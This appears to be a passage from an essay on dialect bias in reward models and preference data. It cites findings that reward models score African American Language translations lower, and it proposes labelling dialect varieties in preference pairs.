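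Ordinary preference data has a similar problem, though it is less visible. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs in mainstream American English and on machine translations of those pairs into African American Language (the paper's term). Accuracy averaged 4 percentage points lower on the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. All 17 also scored the translated answers lower.

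The translations may explain part of that penalty, since speakers had rated them as only moderately natural in an earlier test. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets and had no prompt, so they aren't typical of what reward models score. The lower accuracy is more worrying, since it suggests the models are worse at recognising a helpful or safe answer in the African American variety.

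In human preference data, the standard for which response is better depends on who the annotators are, and the builders often publish little about them. A generator's standard is written in its rules, where a speaker of another dialect can find it and object. The builder can then drop the contrast or limit it to one variety. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) uses minimal pairs such as "chair is black" and "the chair is black" to record whether a feature of Indian English is present, without calling either sentence better. For preference training, the prompt could name the variety, with "The dogs bark" as the chosen response for standard English and "The dogs barks" for a dialect that uses it.
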